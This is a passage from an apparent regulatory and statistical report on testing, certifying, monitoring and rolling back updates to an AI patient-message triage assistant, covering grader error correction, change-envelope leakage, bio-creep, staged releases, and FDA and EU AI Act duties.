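| Score from the grader | 89.8% | 90.5% |

The candidate is 2 points worse but scores 0.7 points better. If physicians grade a sample of the same replies, the company can estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

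*true share = (score − bad accepted) / (good accepted − bad accepted)*

This recovers 92% and 90%, but only if the company measures the error rates separately for each version. If it used the incumbent's error rates for both, the candidate would appear 1.1 points better, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same thing with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two graders placed it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 21.8 and 33.0 points behind. The best corrections using separate error rates for each model put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. These graders could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, which no formula can fully correct.

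Several medical studies have compared automated graders with physicians, with mixed results. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, over 1,296 judgements. It did best on calculations and worst on how well the model applied the medical evidence. But all the answers came from a single model, so the study can't show whether the grader would treat two versions equally. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which tested tools that tell patients how urgently they need care, a grader gave one set of outputs an average of 4.54 out of 6 where clinicians gave 5.75, and agreement was weak. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a medical grader separately on each criterion, since a grader that is good at spotting missing facts may still be bad at judging safety.

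How well physicians agree with each other limits what any of these checks can show. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test, two physicians agreed with each other less than either agreed with the final verdict used as the standard. *JHealthBench-L* also has a useful rule for conflicts of interest, which is to report a model's rank under a second grader as well if the first grader comes from the same developer as the model.

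The grader is also a language model, and its supplier may update it. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Of the judgements Gemini 2.5 Flash got right, version 3.5 got between 4.8% and 11.5% wrong, depending on the prompt. The company should therefore keep the grader on a fixed version and have it grade both models' answers again for every comparison, rather than reuse the incumbent's old scores.

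Graders are least useful for rare harms. Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 2% of drafts have a serious flaw, and its grader flags 80% of flawed drafts but also 5% of good ones. A candidate with a 2% flaw rate would have 6.5% of its drafts flagged. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that sets the passing threshold below 6.5% to allow for uncertainty about the grader. If physicians had checked the grader on 100 flawed and 400 good drafts, and it then graded 10,000 new ones, the threshold would be about 4.7%. Even a perfect candidate would probably fail, because the grader would wrongly flag 5% of its drafts. Physicians who read 500 random drafts and found no serious flaws could rule out a 2% rate directly.

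### Conversations

The assistant answers one message at a time, but patients write back, and a later version might hold a whole conversation. A paired test is harder to run on conversations because once the two versions have given different first replies, the patient's next message will differ too, and the versions are no longer answering the same question.

One solution is to replay a stored conversation up to a certain point and compare only the two versions' next replies. This makes the comparison fair, but the candidate's own earlier replies might have led to a different conversation. Alternatively, another language model can play a patient with the same symptoms and personality for both versions. *DischargeBench* (2026) does this for systems that explain to patients how to look after themselves after leaving hospital, using five personalities and five runs. Whichever method the company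 uses, it should count each conversation as one case, because the replies within it depend on one another.

Conversations are also harder to grade. When three physicians rated the same 20 conversations for *DischargeBench*, they agreed moderately on whether the system sounded natural and responded to the patient, but hardly at all on whether it was clear or clinically relevant. The automated grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but because they agreed so little, this is weak evidence that the grader is reliable. Before the company sets a margin for conversation quality, it should check that its own physicians can agree on what makes a conversation good.

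## Limiting what updates may change, one at a time and in series

A candidate can pass a test for net harm and still change the assistant in ways nobody asked for. Suppose a new guideline makes swelling in one leg after surgery an urgent symptom, and the company fine-tunes the model to apply it. The candidate labels those messages correctly, but it also changes the labels on 8% of messages about coughs, rashes and repeat prescriptions. Half of the new labels are better than the old ones and half are worse. Overall accuracy has not fallen, so the candidate would pass a large enough non-inferiority test.

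A regulator who only wants patients to be no worse off on average can accept this. But a change control plan authorises particular changes, and nobody reviewed a change to how coughs are labelled. The company needs a different test to show that an update changed only what the company declared.

### Declaring where an update may act

Usama and Qadir proposed such a test in November 2026. Before training, the developer defines the *declared change envelope*, the region of inputs where the update may change decisions. The definition can be a rule (patients who had surgery in the last 30 days), a description in words that a fixed language model applies to each message, or a score with a cut-off. The developer then publishes a *hash* of the definition, a short code calculated from its text that would no longer match if anyone edited it. After training, the old and updated versions run on the same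 recent messages. Every decision that differs outside the region counts as leakage.

Physicians don't have to label anything, because the test only measures whether the two versions agree. An improvement outside the region therefore counts as leakage too.

The hash prevents a developer from drawing the region after training, around whatever had changed. The region also has to be small, because a company that declares every message has no leakage by definition and so has not limited the update at all. The method therefore suits a targeted update like the one for leg swelling, but is a poor fit for the assistant's quarterly fine-tuning run, which could change labels on messages of any kind.

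The result is a statement such as "outside the region, the candidate changes at most 2% of decisions", with a 5% risk of certifying a candidate that changes more. If the versions never disagree, 149 messages are enough for a company that fixes that number in advance and checks only once, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. But companies tend to keep checking until they get the result they want. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, recalculating an ordinary limit after every five messages wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the allowed maximum. Their corrected test stays valid however often the company checks. It needs 172 messages if the versions never disagree and typically about 1,070 if the true leakage is 1%, which is less than half a day's traffic at a system as busy as Stanford's.

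### How far real updates leak

The total share of decisions that an update changes has two parts:

*total = m × inside + (1 − m) × outside*

Here *m* is the share of traffic in the declared region, and "inside" and "outside" are the shares of decisions that change in each part. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical exam questions and declared medical questions as its region. Those made up 18.4% of the test traffic. The update changed 22.1% of decisions inside the region and 9.9% outside it:

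*0.184 × 22.1% + 0.816 × 9.9% ≈ 4.1% + 8.1%*

About 12% of all decisions changed, and two-thirds of the changes were outside the region.

Balachandran's label-free check could not have passed this update at a tolerance of 2%, even without leakage, because the intended changes alone come to 4.1%. His second stage, in which physicians label the disagreements, might well have passed it. Accuracy outside the region rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong, so about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong. The rest of the 9.9% that changed went from one wrong answer to another.

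The full experiment used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas, and models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The table gives the results for LoRA updates to the two main models. The "policy" update taught a model to file science and technology news under business, as a company might if it adopted a new internal rule.

| Update | Traffic in declared region | Changed inside | Changed outside | Share of all changes that fell inside |
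|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama, policy | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Rerunning the unchanged models in different batches altered less than 1% of decisions, so chance explains little of this. Larger models were only slightly better, with the medical update leaking 8.4–9.9% at 7 billion weights and 6.9–7.5% at 72 billion.

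Usama and Qadir's main result is that only 7–36% of the changes from such updates fall inside the declared region. That share depends heavily on the mix of traffic, so the leakage rate is better for comparing products. If medical questions had made up 60% of the traffic, 77% of the changes from the Qwen medical update would have fallen inside the region at the same two rates. Leakage may also depend on what lies outside the region. Here that was law, science and news, which a hospital's message assistant rarely handles. Leakage from one kind of patient message to another could be higher or lower.

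The policy update leaked most because the model partly learned to prefer the letter C. In the training questions, "business" was always option C and "science and technology" was always option D. More than 80% of the model's changes outside the region were switches to C. Shuffling the options during training cut the leakage on Qwen from 21.8% to 7.9%. A company could make the same mistake with the assistant if, for instance, nearly all its new urgent examples came from one hospital that begins every message with the same header.

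A description of an update's purpose does not help predict which decisions outside that purpose will change. Usama and Qadir had a language model score how closely each question matched the purpose, but the scores predicted these changes only about as well as chance. For the medical and legal updates, how narrowly the incumbent had preferred its answer was a much better predictor.

### Training an update to stay in its region

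The remedy that worked, *anchoring*, adds a penalty during training:

*loss = loss on the new task + β × distance from the incumbent*

The distance measures how far the candidate's probabilities have moved from the incumbent's on a set of stored, unlabelled questions, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. The penalty discourages changes elsewhere but still lets the model learn the new task.

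Strong anchoring cut leakage on Qwen from 9.9% to 1.4% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.1% for the policy update. The policy update still refiled as many articles as before. All six anchored updates in the table's categories were certified at no more than 5% leakage, after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions. All six were certified again when Usama and Qadir retrained them and tested them on questions held back until the end.

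When the intended gain is small, anchoring reduces it. Across all the medical questions, ordinary training improved Qwen by 2.8 points and anchored training by only 1.5 to 2.2. No version of a third model, Mistral-7B, reliably qualified for the 5% certificate, even with anchoring.

More familiar remedies did worse. Shrinking the policy update to a quarter still left several per cent leakage and lost about half the intended change. Penalising changes on general chat text hardly helped, because the stored questions used for the penalty have to be in the same format as the decisions the company wants to protect.

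A company that fine-tunes a hosted model by uploading examples cannot add this penalty unless the supplier offers it. The nearest substitute is to mix the incumbent model's answers into the training file, but when Usama and Qadir tried that, leakage never fell below 6.5%.

### Certifying labels and certifying replies

The certificates cover decisions, such as a choice between three urgency labels, but not long text. On 2,000 ordinary chat prompts, unanchored updates changed the substance of 40–51% of replies. Anchored updates changed roughly 23–40%, but re-running the unchanged model already changed 11–21%, so no update could be certified at 5% or even 10%. A model bases each word on the words before it, so one tiny difference early on can change the rest of a reply. The company could therefore use this method to certify the assistant's labels but not its drafts.

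An average can also hide a concentrated change. One anchored update, which taught Qwen a set of altered facts, leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the model's answers to one group of related questions. For the assistant, only 8.2% of messages outside the region are urgent, so a change to 5% of those messages could affect more than half of the urgent ones. The company should therefore certify urgent messages as a separate group.

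### Bounds on the weights themselves

Before training, a developer can restrict how far the weights may move, instead of measuring a candidate's changes afterwards. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper and lower limit for each weight, so that every model within those limits meets a stated level of accuracy on the old task. If training pushes a weight past its limit, the software moves it back. The guarantee holds for any training data and any number of successive updates, because every update must stay within the same limits.

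It is difficult to prove something about every possible model within the limits. The method works through the network layer by layer, calculating the worst output that any permitted weights could produce. These worst-case estimates become more pessimistic with each layer, so in a deep network the provable limits can be too tight to allow any useful learning in the early layers. The language experiments avoided this problem by freezing the language model and training only a single layer on top, which sorted comments as hateful or not and reviews as positive, neutral or negative.

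A layer like that could produce the assistant's labels, but not its drafts or any update to the language model's own weights. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy on the old task, so it limits net harm but not leakage. A model within the limits could still get many previously correct answers wrong if it corrected as many others.

### Bio-creep

Small permitted losses add up. If the margin allows each update to lose one point, ten updates in a row can leave the product ten points worse than the version the regulator approved, even though every update passed. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, explains how it happens: one trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, a later trial shows the same for drug C against drug B, and nobody compares C with A or with a placebo. The article proposes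 basing the margin partly on the original placebo trials.

Ten points is the extreme case, because a proper non-inferiority test passes a candidate that is a full point worse only 5% of the time. Candidates with smaller losses pass more often. With 4,900 messages and 8% of flips, as in the earlier calculation, a candidate half a point worse passes about 34% of the time, and with 20,000 messages about 80% of the time. Bigger tests therefore make this kind of decline easier, because a more precise test is more likely to pass a candidate whose true loss is within the margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of drug trials, reaches the conclusion stated in its title and raises the possibility that companies choose wide margins to avoid the cost of very large trials.

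Software makes the problem worse because a company can release an update every month but not a new drug. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated using fixed rules to approve a long series of updates to a diagnostic product. Most of the policies they compared required each update to stay within 5 points on both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) and to do better on at least one.

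In the first simulation below, each candidate looked like a fair trade, losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other, with the measure that lost points alternating. In the second, candidates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and recovered.

| What each candidate must match | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, rise and then swings |
|---|---|---|
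| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Nothing: the product never changes | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing only with the latest version led to a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented that loss but did badly in the second simulation. Once the product had improved well beyond the original, a candidate much worse than the current version could still match the original, so the policy allowed a long series of declines.

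The policy that did well in both simulations compares each candidate with every version approved so far. It also uses an *error budget* to keep the expected number of bad approvals in any fifteen rounds below 0.2. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test is old enough. A variant also increases the budget when a version proves clearly better than its predecessors.

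This caution slows good updates. When every candidate was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the budgeted policy, compared with 79.0% if the company released everything. The policies also assume that patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the better of two models changed periodically, the budgeted policy averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

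According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's device regulator treats retraining on new data as a major change, which needs a new submission, if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. Because this baseline is fixed, a maker can't reset the comparison with each minor update. But small tests rarely detect a significant difference, so the rule gives makers a reason to test on few cases.

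The assistant's draft plan compares each update's handling of urgent messages with that of both the current version and the version the FDA first cleared. This limits slow decline below the original but doesn't protect later gains. If good updates raised the share of urgent messages caught from 85% to 93%, four more updates could each lose up to 3 points and bring it down to 82%, all within the plan. Adding a comparison with the best version released so far would prevent this decline.

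Harmless changes accumulate as well. Usama and Qadir applied four updates in a row, each with its own declared region. Outside all four regions, the final model differed from the original on 19.0% of decisions for Qwen and 41.1% for Llama. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. A company can set an upper limit on this drift by adding up the limits certified for each update, or by comparing the last version directly with the first. For the anchored Qwen series, the sum gave a limit of 12.0% and the direct comparison gave 5.2%. The direct comparison is better evidence. After about twenty updates with limits of 5% each, the sum would reach 100% and no longer rule out any amount of drift.

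An error budget limits the risk of wrong verdicts, but not the total loss from a series of updates. A company can divide a 5% risk of any wrong verdict over an endless series, for example by allowing 3.0% for the first update, 0.76% for the second, 0.34% for the third and so on. Balachandran's method can also cover a whole series from one budget. But even if every verdict is correct, ten updates that each lose less than a point can together lose nearly ten points, so a plan also needs a limit on the total loss.

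### Using one test set again and again

To compare a candidate with the original on new test messages, the company must be able to run the original. If the supplier has switched it off, the company has only the original's saved answers to old test messages, so it has to reuse a test set, which has its own risks.

Even with fresh messages, a company that tests enough bad candidates will eventually have one pass by luck. If the company reuses the messages, the developers also learn something about the test from each result and adjust the next candidate accordingly. After a few rounds, even without cheating, they may have a model that does well on those 4,900 messages but no better on anyone else's.

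Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), four of whose six authors worked at the FDA, looked for ways to reuse a test set safely in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They start by telling the developers only whether each candidate passed or failed. There are then two possible second candidates, one for each result of the first test, four possible third candidates, and so on. Four tests give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible candidates, and ten tests give 1,023. Dividing the 5% risk equally among all the possible candidates keeps the overall risk at 5%, however the developers respond to the results.

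That division is strict, leaving only 0.33% for each of four tests and 0.005% for each of ten. Feng and colleagues relax it by transferring a passing candidate's share of the risk to later tests, and by accounting for the similarity between successive versions, which makes their chances of passing by luck overlap. In their simulations, these methods approved substantially more good updates at the same risk of approving a bad one.

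Even the harsh version can require fewer messages than using a fresh test set for each candidate. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a single set for the assistant's accuracy test would need about 10,000 messages to last for four candidates and 18,000 to last for ten, compared with about 20,000 and 49,000 for fresh sets.

The saving depends on real secrecy, which is hard to maintain in a small company. If a clinician reads the list of negative flips and tells the developers that many involve chest pain, the developers learn much more than whether the update passed. This advice is useful, so the company should get it from a separate set or retire the test set afterwards. After two or three years, the messages may also no longer resemble what patients write.

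Leakage tests largely avoid the problem, because they need no labels and the company can use new messages every time. Usama and Qadir warn that the same correction applies if the company reuses messages to decide which candidates to release. With three candidates for each update, the company would have to divide the fourth update's share of the risk by 81.

### Reassessing the accumulated changes

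In a CERRE paper, Schnurr would normally leave routine updates outside the AI Act's rules on substantial modification, but suggests periodic reassessment as a safeguard against many small changes, weighed against the extra compliance burden. In simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon, no automatic policy could control errors indefinitely without holding back too many good updates. They similarly suggested that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years and let automatic rules handle the updates in between.

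The burden depends on what a reassessment includes. For the message assistant, the central part would be one comparison between the current version and the one originally assessed. If two years of updates had flipped 15% of the results and the total permitted loss were 2 points, the company would need about 2,300 messages. Physicians would have to label the roughly 350 on which the two versions disagreed, fewer than for a single quarterly release. A separate check of urgent messages would take more work because they are rare.

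If every product needed a complete new conformity assessment every two years, much of the effort would go into products that had hardly changed. Notified bodies could end up like the EU's bank supervisors, with so many applications that they have too little time to look into the problems that worry them. Companies would also have a reason to avoid useful updates shortly before each deadline. A limited comparison at fixed intervals, followed by a full assessment only if the product has changed by more than a set limit, would find most of the accumulated change at a fraction of the cost.

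The reviewer could keep a sealed set of messages for this purpose, along with the original version's answers, saved at approval. The reviewer could then still make the comparison after the supplier had retired the original model, and the developers would have had no chance to tune the model to the test. Physicians might need to relabel some messages if guidelines had changed.

Even this would examine one product at a time. In Schnurr's example of the hospital with four linked systems, reassessing the risk score alone would show that it had improved since it was first approved, but would miss the late alarms it caused elsewhere.

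## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing an update

Tests on stored messages can't show how clinicians will use the new drafts, and this month's patients may write about different complaints from last year's. Once an update passes these tests, the company can therefore release it in stages. It first runs the update in the background alongside the current version, then uses it for a small share of patients, and then widens the release or reverses it.

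Suppose the message assistant serves one health system as busy as Stanford's, with about 2,700 messages a day. About 225 of them are urgent, and the current version puts 15% of those in the wrong queue.

### Running the candidate unseen

In *shadow deployment*, the candidate processes live messages, but nobody caring for patients sees its output. According to Innolitics, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices lists this second among five ways to confirm that a device works, ordered by rigour. The paper ranks it as more rigorous than rerunning old patient data and less rigorous than hiring actors to play patients.

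Shadow running quickly exposes technical faults, such as labels in the wrong format or crashes on long messages. It also works well for comparing labels, because both versions handle every message. Testing a 3-point margin requires 690 urgent messages, by the earlier calculation, and those would arrive in just over three days. If the versions disagreed on 8% of all messages in that time, physicians would have about 670 to label.

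Physicians who have seen neither the incumbent's label nor the candidate's should decide how urgent a message is. Using the urgency that hospital staff chose would favour the incumbent, because staff saw its label first and people tend to go along with a label they are shown. The physicians will sometimes find an urgent message that only the candidate caught and that is still waiting in the routine queue, so they need to work on the same day and have a way to alert the hospital so that the patient is treated.

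The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow evidence would be reliable enough to support a review. Shadow evidence may be nearly enough for the urgency labels, but it is much weaker for the drafts because it doesn't show whether clinicians would send a bad one.

### Releasing to 5% of patients

Next, the company gives the candidate to 5% of patients, chosen at random. If it chose one hospital instead, any difference might come from that hospital's patients rather than the update. If it randomly assigned each message to a version, one patient could get replies from both versions in the same week.

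This is a real release, so the company must finish any new assessment first. It would also have to change its draft FDA plan, in which it promises every hospital the same version.

The number of urgent messages the candidate must handle before a rise in misses becomes clear is

*n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) / 19] / (p₁ − p₀)²*

Here *p₀* and *p₁* are the shares of urgent messages that the incumbent and the candidate miss. The 19 is there because the incumbent handles 19 times as many messages as the candidate. As before, the formula allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. In a 5% release, the candidate receives about 11 urgent messages a day.

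| Share of urgent messages missed | Urgent messages needed | Time at a 5% release | Extra messages missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 15% to 18% | 1,060 | 95 days | 32 |
| Rises from 15% to 20% | 410 | 37 days | 21 |
| Rises from 15% to 25% | 120 | 11 days | 12 |
| Rises from 15% to 39% | 26 | 2–3 days | 6 |

The last row shows the candidate that caught only 50 of 82 urgent messages. With a small release, the company would detect a loss that large within days, but it would need three months to detect the largest loss its margin allows. It would have only about a 17% chance of detecting that smaller loss in the first week, so a week without an alarm is a poor reason to widen the release unless stored messages or shadow running have already ruled out a loss of that size.

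Even these times are optimistic, because they assume that staff eventually correct every wrong label. If staff corrected only half of them, a rise from 15% to 18% would take seven months or more to detect. A company that checks for an alarm every day also needs a stricter threshold, which takes longer to reach.

The number of extra misses it takes to detect a problem hardly depends on the size of the release. If every patient got the candidate, the 3-point rise would become clear in under five days, after about 30 extra misses, nearly the same number as at 5%. A small release helps by limiting the harm during delays. Staff may take two days to open a routine message, and somebody at the company then has to look at the figures. With the worst candidate in the table, each day of delay adds 54 missed messages in a full release and fewer than three in a 5% release.

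Changes in common events are much quicker to detect. If the share of replies that clinicians start from the AI draft fell from the Dutch study's 58% to 53%, a 5% release would probably show the drop in about five days. A rise would be harder to interpret, because the drafts might be better or the clinicians less careful.

Comparing the candidate with the incumbent can miss effects that reach both groups of patients. If the candidate marks too many messages urgent, the urgent queue gets longer for everyone, including patients whose messages the incumbent sorted. The difference in waiting times between the groups then stays small, so the company should also compare waiting times with those from before the release.

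### Widening the release or reversing it

Raising the share to 25% cuts the time needed to detect the 3-point rise from 95 days to about 23. The company might therefore spend a week at 5% looking for large failures and a month at 25% looking for smaller ones. It should write down beforehand which results would lead it to reverse the release and who can order the reversal. Software can restore the previous version automatically if labels stop appearing, but a person should judge whether a cluster of complaints justifies a reversal.

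After the full release, the company could keep 5% of patients on the old version for a few months. If misses then rose in both groups, the cause would probably be a change in the patients or their messages. If they rose only among patients on the new version, the update would be the more likely cause. The drawback is that if the update is an improvement, those 5% get the worse version.

### The FDA's discussion paper

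The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is the agency's fullest account so far of how monitoring might work for these products. It is not guidance or policy, and the FDA says it is not announcing what evidence it will expect. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later, but it authorised its first change control plans in 2020.

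The paper contains a grid for judging risk. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on one axis: software that only informs, directs someone to act, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. The other axis is the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. For example, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision.

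The assistant's urgency label is hard to place on the grid. Setting a patient's place in the queue seems closer to acting than informing, but the company could argue that staff eventually read every message. The FDA counts errors in both directions, so labelling every message urgent would not make the product safe. Covington points out that the grid does not specify how much testing or monitoring each position would require. The Chamber wants worked examples but worries that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design for the categories instead of the risks.

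For products on sale, the FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring.

The maker could repeat the original tests at intervals and after a change. Hall Render explains that the assessment before approval would serve as the baseline, so the maker would test a modified device on the same abilities. Repeating the tests would catch the slow decline that comparisons with the latest version can miss. The tests would not detect changes in patients, because the test messages stay the same.

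Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. A random sample of 500 of the assistant's messages a month would contain about 41 urgent ones, of which the incumbent would miss about six. If misses doubled, one month's sample would have about a three-in-four chance of revealing it. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 15% to 18% would take about two years. Reviewers would do better to sample mainly from the routine queue, where the missed urgent messages are.

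The maker could also watch for drift, meaning gradual changes in the patients, the data or the parts of the model. It can do this without knowing the right answers, for example by tracking the share of messages labelled urgent. But a fall in that share could mean that the model has got worse or that the flu season has ended, so drift detection is mainly useful for deciding when to look more closely.

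In Question 20, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work, but recognises that somebody would have to evaluate them too. Suppose a second model checked every label and flagged 80% of missed urgent messages and 5% of non-urgent messages. Each day it would catch 27 of the 34 misses and raise about 125 false alarms, which a hospital might well accept. But the second model would then be part of the product, and updating it could be as dangerous as updating the assistant.

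The FDA thinks change control plans could help with later updates, but accepts that makers may struggle to specify changes to generative products in advance.

### Whether monitoring can justify weaker evidence before release

The most important question for companies is number 18, on whether closer monitoring could make up for "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks.

Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. A study before approval tests one version on one group of patients months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the product, and can find failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest, but its argument is serious.

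Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will do it. The agency's guidance already allows data from after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the FDA has been reluctant to allow this. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

The figures for the message assistant suggest treating different kinds of uncertainty differently. A paired test on stored or shadowed messages can detect a 3-point rise in misses after a few days' traffic, without putting any patient in the wrong queue. Monitoring a 5% release takes three months, during which about 32 patients face a delay. A regulator would have little reason to let the company skip the paired test in exchange for monitoring the release.

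Monitoring is more valuable for questions that tests before release can't answer well, such as whether clinicians become careless. It also suits rare, obvious harms. If one draft in 2,000 is seriously harmful, the full release would produce more than one harmful draft a day, and clinicians already read every draft. Giving them a button to report dangerous drafts could collect evidence far faster than paying physicians to read 3,000 drafts before release, but only if busy clinicians noticed the danger and pressed the button.

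### What the commenters want

Nearly every group asks for "risk-based" oversight, but they mean different things by it. Some of the comments below respond to the August 2026 paper, some to a 2025 request about measuring AI devices in use, and some to a November 2024 FDA meeting on generative AI.

Device manufacturers mostly want to use existing rules. In its comments on the 2025 request, the trade group AdvaMed opposed new monitoring frameworks for AI alone and preferred companies' existing quality systems, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said locked models might need no monitoring after release, while models that keep learning might need it, MedTech Dive reported. That distinction works badly for the message assistant because its patients change between releases, and the supplier's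 service may too, even though its weights stay fixed.

Clinician groups that commented in 2026 want makers to carry the responsibility, Vaidya reported. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, called for oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the 2024 meeting, the American College of Radiology said the FDA had to update its routes to market for generative AI, while AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were enough.

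In December 2025, the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, asked the FDA to update its system for reporting harm so that it captures faults particular to AI. The association's examples, according to the trade magazine 24x7, include unstable algorithms and patients who differ from those in the training data.

At the 2024 meeting, Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called for strong monitoring after release and disclosure whenever a product uses generative AI, according to the FDA's minutes. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, told the same committee that patients need a structured way to give feedback but often don't know where AI is involved in their care, MedTech Dive reported. In the case of the message assistant, a patient who waited three days for an answer about chest pain may have information that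 the software's records lack, but can't report a labelling error without knowing that software chose the label.

The Chamber, a business group, wants monitoring requirements to rise gradually with risk, and objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. The technology group CTA concedes there are few established rules on who should monitor generative tools after hospitals install them, but warns against burdensome mandates and prefers partnerships between the FDA, developers and health organisations.

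In the think-tank paper *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) proposes the reasonable compromise of concentrating extra monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to ordinary safety rules. The message assistant would qualify for this monitoring, but a locked program that measures bones on an X-ray probably would not.

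### Duties to monitor and report

*Post-market monitoring* means systematically collecting evidence about a product after release. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a plan included in the technical documentation. Where relevant, they must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. Device makers can add these requirements to the monitoring plan that medical device law already requires. Hospitals must monitor the system in use and tell the provider about risks they find.

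The US relies more on reports of harm, although the FDA can require monitoring for a particular type of device. RAPS quotes an official who said that one new device regulation requires makers to carry out a plan for managing performance after release. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes an FDA draft guidance that suggests plans for detecting changes in performance and releasing fixes.

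Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the assistant put one ethnic group's messages in a slower queue, the company might have to report that under the AI Act, but it would report a patient's injury under the Medical Device Regulation.

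| Event | EU medical device rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies | Maker reports within 10 days | Maker reports within 30 days; the hospital tells the FDA and the maker within 10 working days |
| A patient suffers serious harm | Within 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated | Maker within 30 days; the hospital tells the maker within 10 working days |
| A fault could have caused such harm | Within 15 days | Maker within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause it |
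| The maker alters devices in use to reduce a health risk | Before acting, except in an emergency | Within 10 working days of starting |

The US rules are in 21 CFR parts 803 and 806. The maker has only five working days to report an event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

These duties are a poor way to find a regression. The incumbent already misses about 1,000 urgent messages a month, and most of those patients come to no serious harm. If an update added 200 more misses, each would look like the earlier ones, so someone would have to count them to detect the increase. EU device law partly addresses this by also requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks.

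### Going back to the earlier version

Restoring the incumbent is a change to the product, but regulators usually have little reason to review the incumbent again. In the US, the FDA's exception for returning software to its last cleared specification should usually apply. If the incumbent is later than the last cleared version and was released under a change control plan, the plan should authorise the return, as the assistant's draft plan does. In the EU, the company should describe the return in its technical documentation and ask its notified body to keep both versions on the certificate, because approval of the new version might otherwise leave the old one's status unclear.

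The company may still have to report the rollback. Under part 806, a "correction" includes modifying a device without removing it from where people use it, so restoring old software because the new version missed emergencies would normally count. Fixing the new version would also count. If the company decides that a correction does not need reporting, it must record its reasons. Setting an alarm threshold in advance helps, because it is harder to describe a rollback as routine tuning when the company's own safety limit triggered it.

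Before restoring the incumbent, the company should save the failed version with its prompt, documents, settings and logs. Under EU law, a maker investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the product in a way that could hide the cause. This does not appear to prevent an emergency rollback, but a company would find it hard to justify overwriting the only copy of the failed version. The company should also run the incumbent on messages that the candidate recently labelled routine, in case an urgent one is still waiting.

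When withdrawing an update, the company must restore the whole earlier combination, including the weights and prompt. Running the old weights with the new prompt would create an untested product, which counts as a new update. Staff corrections made while the candidate was running must also be marked in the records, because some will reflect its mistakes and could otherwise enter the training data for the next version.

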